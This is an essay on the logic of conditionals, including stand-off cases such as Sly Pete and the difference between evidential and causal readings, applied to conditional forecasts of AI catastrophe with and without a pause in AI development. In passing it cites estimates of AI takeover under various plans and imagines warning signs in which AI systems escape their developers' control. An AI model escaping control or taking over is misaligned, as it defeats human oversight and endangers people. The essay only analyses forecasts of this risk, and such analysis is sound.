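If a conditional is void when its antecedent is false, import-export holds for ordinary sentences A, B and C, because "if A, then if B, C" and "if A and B, C" are both void unless A and B are true, in which case both have the same truth value as C. We can analyse McGee's election example in the same way.

| Winner | If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't, Anderson will | A Republican will win | If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will |
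|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan (0.70) | Void | True | Void |
| Anderson (0.05) | True | True | True |
| Carter (0.25) | Void | False | False |

The nested sentence is never false, so its probability is 1. The conclusion is true in one row, which has probability 0.05, and false in another, which has probability 0.25, so its probability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 1/6.

Égré and colleagues call an inference valid if its conclusion is never false when none of its premises is false. McGee's argument passes this test, because its conclusion is false only if Carter wins, and then one of the premises is false too. But the test allows a true premise to lead to a void conclusion, as happens if Reagan wins. The chance of a Reagan win makes "a Republican will win" probable but adds nothing to the probability of the conclusion.

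By this test, A⊃C and "if A, C" entail each other, as in Gibbard's collapse result, because they are false in exactly the same cases on de Finetti's table. But when A is false, A⊃C is true and "if A, C" is void. They also behave differently inside longer sentences. "If A, C" entails "it's not the case that if A, not C", but A⊃C doesn't entail that A⊃not C is false. The collapse is harmless because it doesn't let us replace one with the other.

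Cooper and John Cantwell each proposed a table that differs from de Finetti's by giving a conditional with a void antecedent the value of its consequent. On this table, line 2 of the proof can fail. If A is a conditional that turns out void and C is false, "if A⊃C and A, then C" is false, even though A⊃C and A entail C in ordinary logic. If A is never void, the two tables agree, and the harmless form of the collapse remains.

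### Detaching from a probable "no pause"

A forecaster might say, "If there is no pause, then if alignment is unsolved, doom follows." Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Suppose she also thinks there will probably be no pause. These two beliefs may not justify the conclusion that if alignment is unsolved, doom probably follows.

The probabilities below are invented. This forecaster expects that if alignment turned out to be unsolved, governments would probably notice and impose a pause.

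| | Unsolved, doom | Unsolved, no doom | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Pause | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

By import-export, her nested forecast has probability P(doom | no pause and unsolved) = 0.09/0.10 = 0.90. "There will be no pause" has probability 0.80, but "if alignment is unsolved, doom follows" has probability only 0.10/0.25 = 0.40.

She can't detach the inner conditional because most of the probability of "no pause" comes from worlds where alignment is solved. What matters is how likely a pause is if alignment is *unsolved*:

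P(doom|unsolved) = P(doom|no pause and unsolved) × P(no pause|unsolved) + P(doom|pause and unsolved) × P(pause|unsolved).

Her P(no pause|unsolved) is 0.10/0.25, or 0.40, so the first product is 0.36 and the second is 0.04. If she learns for certain that there will be no pause, she strikes out the "Pause" row, and her probability for "if alignment is unsolved, doom follows" rises from 0.40 to 0.90.

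## Sly Pete and opposed conditionals on good evidence

Evidence such as news that there will be no pause can greatly change a person's confidence in a conditional, so if two people know different things, one may accept "if A, C" while the other accepts "if A, not C". In the 1981 paper that also contains his collapse proof, Gibbard describes a poker game in which this happens even though neither person has a relevant false belief.

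### Two notes about a poker game

Sly Pete, a shrewd player and a cheat, is playing poker against Mr. Stone on a Mississippi riverboat. Pete must either fold, giving up the round, or call, in which case both men show their cards and the better hand wins. Zack has seen Stone's hand and secretly signalled it to Pete. He hasn't seen Pete's hand, but he knows that Pete won't call with a losing hand. Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is worse, but he doesn't know about the signal. Stone grows suspicious and has the room cleared, so neither Zack nor Jack sees what Pete does.

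Zack accepts "if Pete called, he won", and Jack accepts "if Pete called, he lost". In Schwarz's version, in *Gibbard and Jackson on the probability of conditionals*, each man sends his conditional in a note to someone who trusts them both but can't tell who wrote which. The recipient concludes that Pete folded.

| | Zack's evidence | Jack's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pete has the better hand and calls | Leaves it open | Rules it out |
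| Pete has the better hand and folds | Leaves it open | Rules it out |
| Pete has the worse hand and calls | Rules it out | Leaves it open |
| Pete has the worse hand and folds | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

The last row describes what happened, and neither man has ruled it out. By Adams' thesis, Zack should give "if Pete called, he won" a probability of 1 and Jack should give it 0. The reader uses one note to rule out a call that lost and the other to rule out a call that won, so she can conclude that Pete didn't call, even though she still doesn't know who had the better hand.

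### Gibbard's argument

Gibbard argued from this case that conditionals don't state propositions.

1. Neither Zack nor Jack has a false belief about anything relevant.
2. Anyone who sincerely asserts something false is mistaken about something relevant.
3. So if the two notes state propositions, both propositions are true.
4. "If A, C" and "if A, not C" can't both be true, at least when A is possible.
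5. So either the notes don't state propositions, or what each one states depends on its writer's evidence.
6. But the reader understands both notes without knowing who wrote them or what the writers knew.

Philosophers call the fourth line Conditional Non-Contradiction. The fifth line leaves a way out, because the two propositions needn't conflict if "if Pete called, he won" expresses one proposition when Zack writes it and would have expressed another if Jack had written it. Gibbard thought this made the proposition depend too heavily on the speaker's state of mind. According to the sixth line, the reader also couldn't tell which propositions she was learning.

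The argument is not stated in terms of probability, but Frank Jackson pointed out to Schwarz that the story raises a problem about probability too. Schwarz illustrates it with two fair coins. Suppose one observer learns only that the coins landed alike, and another learns only that the second coin landed tails. The first should accept "if the first coin landed heads, they landed alike", and the second should reject it. If both coins landed tails, what each observer learned is true.

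Suppose the conditional states a single proposition X, whose probability is above 0.8 given that the coins landed alike and below 0.2 given that the second coin landed tails. Each piece of evidence has a probability of 0.50. So the cases where the coins landed alike and X is false have a total probability below 0.10, and so do the cases where the second coin landed tails and X is true. Every case with two tails belongs to one of these groups, so two tails must have a probability below 0.20. But its probability is 0.25, so no single proposition can meet both conditions.

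Schwarz concludes that we can't trust our intuitions about which evidence supports a conditional, but that seems too drastic. The probability that the coins landed alike, given that the first landed heads, is 1 on the first observer's evidence and 0 on the second's, so the intuitions match conditional probability. They are wrong only if they are about the probability of a single proposition X.

### Whether Zack was wrong

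Weirich rejects the second line of Gibbard's argument and thinks Zack's conditional is false, because Pete had the losing hand. On this account, Zack knew that Pete would have called only if calling would have won, and wrongly inferred that if Pete called, he won. Michael Pendlebury agrees that Zack was wrong, but William Lycan thinks he was right.

Ordinary speakers also disagree about "if Pete calls, he will win". Dudman reports in *Jackson Classifying Conditionals* that in Gibbard's informal polls, most respondents said they would accept it in Zack's place, but some wouldn't. Dudman thinks both answers are reasonable. Someone who relies on Pete's secret knowledge will infer that he will call only with a winning hand, while someone who relies on the cards staying as they are will say that he may have the weaker hand, and would then lose if he called.

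Jack's evidence is better in this story because he has seen the cards. If we knew everything the two men know and then heard that Pete had called after all, we would probably suppose that he had misread the signal, not that his cards had improved. But in other stand-offs, neither person's evidence is better.

*Conversation and Conditionals* (Williams 2006) presents Jonathan Bennett's example of a system of levers and water gates. If lever 1 is down and someone raises the top gate, the water flows left. If lever 2 is down and someone raises the top gate, the water flows right. If both levers are down, nobody can raise the gate. Abel sees that lever 1 is down and says, "If the top gate is raised, the water will flow left." Cain sees that lever 2 is down and says, "If the top gate is raised, the water will flow right." A hearer who trusts them both can infer that the gate will stay shut.

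Kai von Fintel thinks the poker story has flaws, so in *Indicative Conditionals* (1998) he uses a similar example from Edgington. Two spies watch a gang boss and three hit-men, Tom, Dick and Harry, from different peep-holes. One sees Tom leave, hears the boss order a killing, and concludes that if the boss didn't tell Harry, he told Dick. The other sees Dick leave and concludes that if the boss didn't tell Harry, he told Tom. In fact the boss told Harry. Edgington argues that the conditionals can't both be true, because they conflict, and can't both be false, because neither spy has made a mistake. She also argues that it can't be that just one is false, because nothing favours either spy. She concludes that the conditionals shouldn't be assessed as true or false.

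Weirich could answer that both conditionals are false, because nothing favours left over right when both levers are down. Weirich gives this answer to a symmetrical case of David Barnett's, in which Barnett is certain that if there is only one conscious being, it is him, and everyone else is certain that it isn't. Weirich says that neither conditional is true, because nothing in the world would make the lone conscious being one person rather than another.

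But this answer fits badly with Weirich's Entailment Argument. If a fact about all the nuts in a jar can entail a conditional about the nut someone selects, then the rules and the position of lever 1 seem to entail what Abel said, because they rule out water flowing anywhere but left when the gate is raised. By the same reasoning, the rules and the position of lever 2 entail what Cain said. So Weirich's argument suggests that both conditionals are true.

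Defenders of the material conditional agree that both conditionals are true. "Called ⊃ won" and "called ⊃ lost" are both true if Pete folded, and together they entail that he did. This view explains the reader's inference better than any other, but its defenders have to deny that the two notes conflict.

### No proposition, or one for each speaker

Gibbard, Edgington and Bennett accept the argument. On their view, each man is confident of an outcome on the supposition that Pete called, and no further fact could make either note true or false. The notes still conflict because nobody can be confident of both a win and a loss on the same supposition. De Finetti's truth table also makes both notes void once Pete folds, so neither man has said anything false.

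Goldstein objects in *Sly Pete in Dynamic Semantics* that the suppositional view is incomplete as a theory of communication, because it explains when Zack may assert his conditional but not how the reader should respond. She can't adopt both Zack's conditional probability of 1 and Jack's of 0. Edgington's answer to Williamson's example of the two engineers helps, since a speaker certain of a conditional is also committed to the material conditional, which the reader can add to her beliefs. It is less clear what she should do with a note whose writer is only 70 percent confident.

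Stalnaker took the other option in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, allowing that each speaker may state a different proposition. But he admitted that such propositions would be so closely tied to the speaker's state of mind that we could hardly separate them from the context. Von Fintel defends this approach. On his account, Zack's note means roughly that, given what Zack knows, Pete must have won if he called. Jack's note means roughly that, given what Jack knows, Pete must have lost if he called, so both notes can be true.

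This seems to leave Zack and Jack with nothing to disagree about. Von Fintel replies with an example from Grice. Before an election, one person says that either X or Y will win, and another says that either Y or Z will. If Y wins, both statements are true, but they may still disagree about the voters and the electoral system. So people can disagree about the grounds for their statements even when the statements are compatible.

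That is right about the election, but Zack and Jack have each seen part of the game, and their views of it don't conflict. If Jack read Zack's note, he would reject the conditional itself, even if he knew that Zack had good grounds for it. By contrast, someone who heard both remarks about the election could accept both. Goldstein asks why nobody can accept the two notes together if they state compatible propositions.

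The anonymous notes are less of a problem for this view than Gibbard thought. The reader knows that whoever wrote "if Pete called, he won" must have evidence ruling out that Pete called and lost. She needs nothing more from that note, so she doesn't have to know which proposition the writer stated. But on this account her inference is about the writer's evidence, when she seems to be reasoning about Pete.

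Brian Weatherson has proposed that the truth of a conditional depends partly on who assesses it. The same note can then be true for Zack and false for Jack, so Jack can reject the very claim Zack made. But from Jack's position, Zack has sincerely said something false without being mistaken about anything, which contradicts the second line of Gibbard's argument. Goldstein also notes that Weatherson has doubts about whether people in a stand-off really disagree. If they don't, Weatherson's relativism loses one of its main advantages over Stalnaker's proposal.

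### What the hearer is left with

Williams looks for a single context in which both conditionals are true. He counts a world as open if the people in the conversation haven't jointly ruled it out. On his theory, "if A, C" is true when C is true in all the closest open worlds where A is true. Once the hearer accepts what Abel said, she rules out the worlds where someone raises the gate and the water doesn't flow left. When she then accepts what Cain said, she rules out the remaining worlds where someone raises the gate.

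There are now no open worlds where anyone raises the gate. "At all the closest open worlds where the gate is raised, the water flows left" is true because there is no such world to make it false. It is also true with "right" in place of "left", for the same reason. Conditional Non-Contradiction fails, but only because the conversation has excluded the antecedent. Williams can therefore avoid saying that Abel and Cain are each talking about their own evidence, or talking past each other.

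However, conditionals are too easily true in this sense. In the same context, "if the top gate is raised, the water will turn to wine" is true as well. Abel and Cain also seemed to be right before anyone had combined their reports. And after reading both notes about Pete, the reader would say that he didn't call, rather than that if he called he won and also that if he called he lost.

Goldstein's theory gives that result by making a conditional an instruction for changing one's information, as follows.

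1. "If Pete called, he won" requires a live possibility that Pete called. The reader has one.
2. The conditional removes the possibility that he called and lost. At this point she accepts it.
3. "If Pete called, he lost" also requires a live possibility that he called. She still has one, in which he won, and the second conditional removes it.
4. Only possibilities in which he folded remain. Both conditionals require a live possibility that he called, so she can no longer accept either.

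Usually, someone who accepts what a trusted source says can repeat it to others. Here the reader learns something from each note but can't then assert what either one says. If Zack and Jack exchanged notes and trusted each other, they would be in the same position, and both would conclude that Pete folded. Goldstein calls their disagreement "productive", because a third person can learn from both sides, and "compatible", because some possible worlds are consistent with both men's information.

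The theory describes the conversation well. But because it has a conditional remove the same possibilities as the material conditional does, it has the same trouble with negated conditionals unless we change the usual rule for "not", as Goldstein suggests. The theory also implies that nobody can accept an indicative conditional after ruling out its antecedent, although people do say, "I know that Oswald shot Kennedy. But I also know that if he didn't, someone else did." Goldstein replies that this sounds worse with the sentences reversed, and that the theory could let people accept such a conditional if they would believe its consequent on learning its antecedent. That change wouldn't affect the reader of the notes, because even supposing that Pete called, she has no reason to expect a win rather than a loss.

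A greater limitation is that acceptance is all or nothing. Someone accepts "if A, C" only if C is true in every live case where A is true, so the theory doesn't determine how confident to be when C is true in two out of three such cases.

### Stand-offs with "would"

Philosophers who deny that indicative conditionals have truth values often think that counterfactuals do. In *Subjunctive Biscuit and Stand-Off Conditionals*, Swanson argues that stand-offs also occur with subjunctive conditionals, the kind that use "were" or "would". In his example, everyone in a family knows that if the parents go to London, they will take Al, Bert, Carl and exactly one of the three sisters Dawn, Eve and Fran. All three sisters enter a room with their parents, and two of the sisters leave. Al sees Fran leave and hears another sister leave, but he can't tell which. He then hears the parents promise the remaining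 sister that they will take her. Bert sees Eve leave and hears the same promise.

Al tells Carl that he wants to go to London and that "if Dawn weren't with us, Eve would be". Bert says the same, but with Fran in place of Eve. Neither has a relevant false belief. A year later, the trip hasn't happened, and they can make the same claims about the past. Al can say that if Dawn hadn't been the sister with them, Eve would have been, and Bert can say the same of Fran.

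One could object that the brothers are entitled only to indicatives, such as Al's "if it isn't Dawn, it's Eve". Perhaps the parents would have taken Fran if they hadn't chosen Dawn, and Al's evidence doesn't bear on that. Swanson would reply that "would" is natural here because Al is describing a trip he wishes for, and that he is still reasoning from his evidence about the promise. If so, we can't tell from a conditional's grammar whether it can produce a stand-off.

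Jackson held that after Pete's game Zack should give "if Pete had called, he would have won" only a 50 percent chance, because he doesn't know whose hand was better. Dudman replied that Jackson chose to hold the cards fixed, when Zack could equally well hold Pete's secret knowledge fixed. In Dudman's variation, someone shoots Pete dead just as an observer in Zack's position is saying, "If he calls, he will win." The observer then switches to "If he had called, he would have won", apparently on the same grounds.

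These cases commit each reply to Gibbard to a further claim about subjunctives. If stand-offs show that indicatives lack truth values, some subjunctives lack them too. Swanson notes that Edgington would welcome this result but that Gibbard and Bennett might not. If stand-offs show instead that an indicative's truth depends on the speaker's or the assessor's evidence, the truth of some subjunctives must depend on it too. Williams says that his solution doesn't cover counterfactuals, and Goldstein leaves them for later work. Adam Morton and others doubt that there are any counterfactual stand-offs.

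### When neither person is mistaken

A stand-off between someone certain of the indicative "If A, C" and someone certain of "If A, not C" is possible only if A is false. The first has ruled out "A and not C" and the second has ruled out "A and C". If neither has ruled out anything true, A must be false. So if Pete had called, either Zack or Jack would have been wrong about something.

Two people who are less than certain can accept opposed conditionals without either having made a mistake, even if the antecedent is true. One person's evidence may make C 90 percent likely given A, while another's makes it 10 percent likely. If A turns out to be true, one of them will have expected the wrong outcome, but both may have reasoned correctly from true evidence. This holds whether or not Gibbard was right that conditionals state no propositions.

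## What a conditional forecast of AI catastrophe states

Zack and Jack knew what would count as Pete calling, but someone who forecasts doom "if there is no pause" has to decide what would count as a pause. She also has to decide whether she is estimating how likely doom is given the news that there will be no pause, or how likely it would be if someone prevented one. Few published forecasts specify both.

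### Conditionals in print

The best-known conditional about AI catastrophe is the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives no number. "It" is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. On Adams' account, someone can assert this conditional if, supposing that someone builds superintelligence, they think it very probable that everyone dies. They can assert it even if they think that nobody will build superintelligence, which is the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for.

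Numerical forecasts often have a condition that is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that does most non-physical work better than nearly all professionals. That date is conditional on most of the institute's panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80 percent likely. Someone who held both views would give AGI by 2050 an overall probability of 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40. On the same condition, the median expert gives AGI by 2065 a probability of 75 percent, which makes the overall probability 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.60. Someone who held all three views would therefore have an unconditional median date between 2050 and 2065.

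The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts several milestones, including an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. One author puts the probability of this happening by January 2030 at 60 percent. The project's forecasts are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The project admits that this condition was unclear before. Its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical delays, but some authors assumed there would be none.

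Several people have published estimates of the probability of catastrophe with and without something like a pause. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the risks that would remain under Plan A in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under five plans that require different amounts of political will. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years.

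| Source | Antecedent | Consequent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Plan A goes ahead | Total catastrophe | About 15% |
| Kokotajlo | The current race continues | Loss of control over AI | Above 50% |
| Greenblatt | Strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work | AI takeover | 7% |
| Greenblatt | Almost no dedicated safety effort | AI takeover | 75% |
| Median expert | Slow AI progress to 2030 | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
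| Median expert | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |

An unconditional forecast can also depend on a conditional one. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, lists its founder Joep Meindertsma's probability of doom as 40 percent, with a note that the remaining 60 percent is largely "we can pause". Suppose that 50 of those 60 points are cases where a pause happens, and that doom happens only without one. His probability of doom given no pause would then be 0.40/0.50, or 0.80, twice his overall figure.

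### Learning of no pause and preventing one

In an invented case, governments respond to warning signs, such as AI systems escaping their developers' control. A pause in AI development halves the risk of doom whether or not there are warning signs.

| | Warning signs | No warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a pause | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of doom without a pause | 0.80 | 0.20 |
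| Probability of doom with a pause | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Suppose a forecaster with these beliefs learns that there will be no pause. This is partly good news, because governments would probably have paused if the signs had appeared. "Signs and no pause" has a probability of 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, and "no signs and no pause" has a probability of 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. The probability of warning signs therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.10/0.50, or 0.20, and

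P(doom|no pause) = 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32.

Now suppose someone prevents a pause whatever the signs turn out to be, perhaps by blocking every bill that would impose one. That doesn't make the signs any less likely, so their probability stays at 0.50. The probability of doom is then

0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50.

A conditional forecast can state how likely C is on learning that A (the evidential reading) or how likely C would be if A were brought about (the causal reading). Statisticians write the second quantity as P(C|do(A)). The same arithmetic gave Kaufmann's two answers about the bags. Imaging also gives 0.50 here, provided it moves each pause world's weight to no-pause worlds with the same signs.

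Adams' thesis covers only the evidential reading, but several philosophers think that conditionals with "will", such as "if there is no pause, there will be doom", can also have a causal reading. A forecaster with these beliefs who says "50 percent" is right on the causal reading and 18 points too high on the evidential one. She could show which reading she means by saying "if it turns out that nobody paused" for the evidential one or "if we were to block a pause" for the causal one.

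The two readings agree if whatever leads to a pause has no other bearing on doom. If governments were equally likely to pause with and without warning signs, both figures would be 0.50. The evidential figure can also be higher, for example if competent governments are more likely to pause and also handle AI better in other ways. News that there will be no pause is then evidence of incompetence, so doom is more likely given that news than it would be if an accident prevented the pause.

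Greenblatt's plans differ in political will as well as in time for safety work, so we can't take the gap between 7 and 75 percent as the effect of a ten-year delay. A world with enough political will for his first plan would probably be safer in other ways too. The Forecasting Research Institute says its results show a fivefold increase in risk from moving to a world of rapid progress, although it claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk. Experts asked to imagine rapid progress may also have imagined fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation.

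The AI Futures Project's condition that nobody slows AI down raises a similar question. If we learned that the condition held, we might infer that progress had been too slow to alarm anyone. The project presumably wants to exclude that inference, since it is asking how fast AI could advance without interference.

In other cases the evidential reading is clearly right. One is a forecast of whether AGI will arrive by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, because arriving before 2100 couldn't cause it to arrive by 2050. Another is a pilot survey by METR (2025), which measures the abilities of AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten people with strong forecasting records predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, so that METR could better interpret its test results. Someone who has just seen a test result wants to know what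 it indicates, whether or not it causes anything.

### Which figure a decision needs

A government deciding whether to pause seems to need the causal figures. In the invented case, a pause halves the risk in both columns of the table, so the probability of doom is 0.50 if someone prevents a pause and 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.25 if someone imposes one. The evidential figures make a pause look slightly harmful because warning signs are 80 percent likely given a pause. P(doom|pause) is therefore 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.34, compared with 0.32 given no pause.

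Philosophers disagree about whether decisions should always use the causal figures. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Your choice can't change what is in the closed box, so taking both gets you $1,000 more. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with far more than people who take both. Price (2011) describes this as a conflict between a principle of choice sensitive to causes and one sensitive only to evidence.

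In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defends causal decision theory, on which you should take both boxes. He thinks some of its supposed problems are really problems for our theories of subjunctive supposition, which is supposing that one *were* to do something. The causal figure for a pause faces the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what to hold fixed. We held the warning signs fixed, but a person who blocked every bill might also change how companies behave.

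An evidential decision theorist needn't recommend against the pause in our example, because a government about to decide already knows whether the signs have appeared. If they have, its probability of doom is 0.80 without a pause and 0.40 with one, on either reading. The misleading comparison of 0.32 with 0.34 arises only for outsiders who have to guess from what the government does whether the signs have appeared.

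The dispute matters when a choice is evidence of something the chooser can't observe. Suppose a government thinks its rival reasons much as it does but won't learn of the government's decision in time to respond. An evidential decision theorist can count the government's pause as a sign that the rival will pause too, and so as a reason to pause. A causal decision theorist can't count that sign as a reason, because neither decision affects the other.

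### What conditional markets measure

A conditional prediction market uses the called-off bets that de Finetti compared with conditionals. In an example from *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022), one person stakes $9 that emissions will rise if a climate treaty becomes law, and another stakes $1 that they will fall. If the treaty never becomes law, both get their money back. A market that settles at these odds implies that P(emissions rise|treaty) is about 0.90.

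In *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a talk, the economist Robin Hanson builds the same price from two ordinary contracts. One pays $1 if the US moves its troops, and the other pays $1 if it moves them and there is a war. The price of the second divided by the price of the first is the probability of war given the move. Both contracts are worthless if the troops stay, so nobody needs a refund. Hanson has proposed that institutions use such prices to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy.

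Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, objects that the prices are conditional probabilities and don't measure the effect of a decision. In 2022, a market that used points instead of money put the probability of a nuclear launch in combat at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Dynomight calculated a probability of 5.4 percent if NATO didn't, using two related markets. Dynomight thought escalation probably explained the difference, but traders could also have reasoned that only aggressive leaders would declare a no-fly zone, and that such leaders would take other risks. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post from 2015, gives an example in which the winner of an election has no effect on whether the US suffers a nuclear attack, but the probability of an attack still depends on which winner one conditions on.

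In the same way, a market on the invented case would put doom at 0.32 without a pause and 0.34 with one. (The catastrophe would have to leave traders alive to collect.)

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by Dynomight, argues that the problem remains even if the market price makes the decision. In its example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The coin with the higher price is tossed, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

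If you expect other traders to discover whether B always lands heads or always lands tails, you should pay more for B than for A. You will win if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and you will get your money back. A contract on B could then be worth nearly $1, although you think B has only a 59 percent chance of landing heads.

Dynomight also argues that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as low prices cancel the bets. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if the price ends above the threshold but disagree about how likely the outcome is if it ends below, which gives them different overall probabilities. Because all bets are refunded if the price ends below the threshold, both traders expect the same return from any contract and will pay the same for it. No payout rule can therefore get both of them to bid their true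 probabilities.

According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, Bolton Bailey then tried the coin experiment with markets on the forecasting site Manifold. Traders bid coin B well above coin A while coin B's nature was still secret, but the prices were accurate by the close of trading, a day after it was revealed.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in such cases are badly biased, but he says the bias arises only when traders set the price, new information then comes out, and someone uses it to decide. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends letting people with inside knowledge trade, announcing when the decision will be made, and deciding as soon as the prices are set. If the timing is uncertain, "wait" can be one of the options at each stage.

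Hanson is right about the invented case. If traders bet after everyone knows whether there are warning signs, the price of doom given no pause will be either 0.80 or 0.20, and in each case it will match the correct causal probability. But his remedy suits a company deciding on a fixed date whether to dismiss its chief executive. A market on an AI pause would probably run for years as new evidence appeared, and no government has promised to decide when trading closes.

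Hanson also suggests rejecting 5 percent of accepted proposals at random. Suppose that a government that has decided on a pause holds a lottery that cancels it one time in twenty. The signs are 80 percent likely once the government has decided on a pause, so doom has a probability of 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68 if the lottery cancels the pause and 0.34 if the pause goes ahead. These figures correctly show that a pause halves the risk. But the market would have to be conditional on the lottery's result, because the random rejections would raise the price of doom given no pause *for any reason* only from 0.32 to about 0.34. It is also hard to imagine a government that feared extinction leaving the decision to chance.

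### Forecasts that nobody scores

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives doom a probability of 0.32 conditional on no pause scores 0.68², or about 0.46, if there is no pause and doom follows. If there is no pause and no doom, she scores 0.32², or about 0.10. If there is a pause, she gets no score.

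We could score a forecaster in every case by using the material conditional, but that would reward a different answer. In the invented case, "no pause ⊃ doom" has a probability of 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, so a forecaster who wanted a good score would say 66 percent. We also can't observe what would have happened without a pause.

Leaving out the cases with a pause gives her a reason to report her conditional probability. If she states x, her expected penalty is

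0.50 × [0.32 × (1 − x)² + 0.68 × x²],

which is lowest when x = 0.32. Scoring therefore favours the evidential reading, as betting does. If the question was about the effect of preventing a pause, and she gives her honest answer of 0.50, she should expect a worse score than if she had said 0.32.

The 0.50 in front of the brackets is the probability that there will be no pause. When an antecedent is unlikely, a careless answer barely worsens the forecaster's expected score. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance, so Kokotajlo's 15 percent will probably never be scored. Similarly, if Yudkowsky and Soares persuade everyone not to build superintelligence, nobody will find out whether they were right about what it would have done.

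A forecaster who gives one probability of doom with a pause and another without can be scored on at most one of them. We can't tell from her score whether she was right about the difference a pause makes, which is what a government would most want to know. A good record on other conditional questions is a reason to trust her, but scores on those questions have the same limit, so the record mostly supports her judgment of what a pause would be evidence of, rather than what it would cause.

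### What counts as a pause

To score a forecast, someone also has to decide whether its antecedent came true. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this difficulty with a question about when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute decided this didn't count, because the models had already been released.

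"Pause" is much vaguer than "restrict the initial public release". It could cover a company that stops all its training for two weeks to fix a security problem, or one that suspends only its riskiest experiments for longer. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents mentioned Anthropic's voluntary withholding of its Mythos model, a milder kind of restraint because a company can withhold one model while training the next.

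Even if one company halted completely, the others would be free to continue. Whether such a halt counts as a pause can change the forecast a great deal. The table below splits the "No pause" row of the forecaster's original table, again using invented numbers.

| | Probability | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|
| No company halts training | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Only short halts at single companies | 0.50 | 0.44 |
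| A lasting international halt | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If only a lasting international halt counts as a pause, P(doom|no pause) is (0.18 + 0.22)/0.80, or 0.50, as before. If any halt counts, it is 0.60. News that one company had briefly halted its training would rule out the first row. The 0.50 forecast would then fall to 0.44, and the 0.60 forecast would be void because its antecedent would be false.

A definition would also have to cover slowdowns. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group behind Plan A wants to "slow everything down". Under the plan, AI research continues for years at a more ordinary pace and then stops for a time in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts. Kokotajlo's 15 percent is also conditional on much else in the plan, including openness about research and a way to destroy new computing power if the deal collapses, so we can't read it as his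 probability of catastrophe given a pause in general.

Those safeguards are there because a temporary pause might be worse than no pause. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the worry that, if the deal broke down, the race to superintelligence would be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal, though it questions whether speed is a major cause of the risk. If that worry is right, "if there is a pause" covers some of the safest futures and some of the most dangerous. A forecaster who gives a single probability of catastrophe if there is a pause is averaging over these futures, weighted by how likely she thinks the pause is to last.

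## When two conditional forecasts disagree

Suppose one forecaster says that doom is 50 percent likely if there is no pause, and another says 5 percent. Even if they agree on what counts as a pause, they may interpret the conditional differently, rely on different evidence, or judge the same evidence differently. Any one of these differences could produce the gap.

Suppose an AI system has a 50 percent chance of having a dangerous flaw, and a safety test reliably shows whether it does. A board's rule is to pause if the test finds a flaw and not to pause otherwise, but 5 percent of the time the board does the opposite. Doom follows only if the system has the flaw and the board doesn't pause.

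| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| No flaw | 0.025 | 0.475 |

A forecaster who knows all this, but not the test result, should put the probability of doom given no pause at 0.025/0.50 = 0.05. On the causal reading, where someone blocks a pause whatever the test shows, she should put it at 0.50. So two people with the same beliefs can give forecasts of 5 and 50 percent, and they can resolve the apparent disagreement just by saying which reading they mean.

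Suppose both forecasters are giving the evidential figure, but one has never heard of the board's rule. He has no reason to treat the absence of a pause as a sign of a clean test, so he says 50 percent. He will lower his forecast to 5 percent when he learns the rule.

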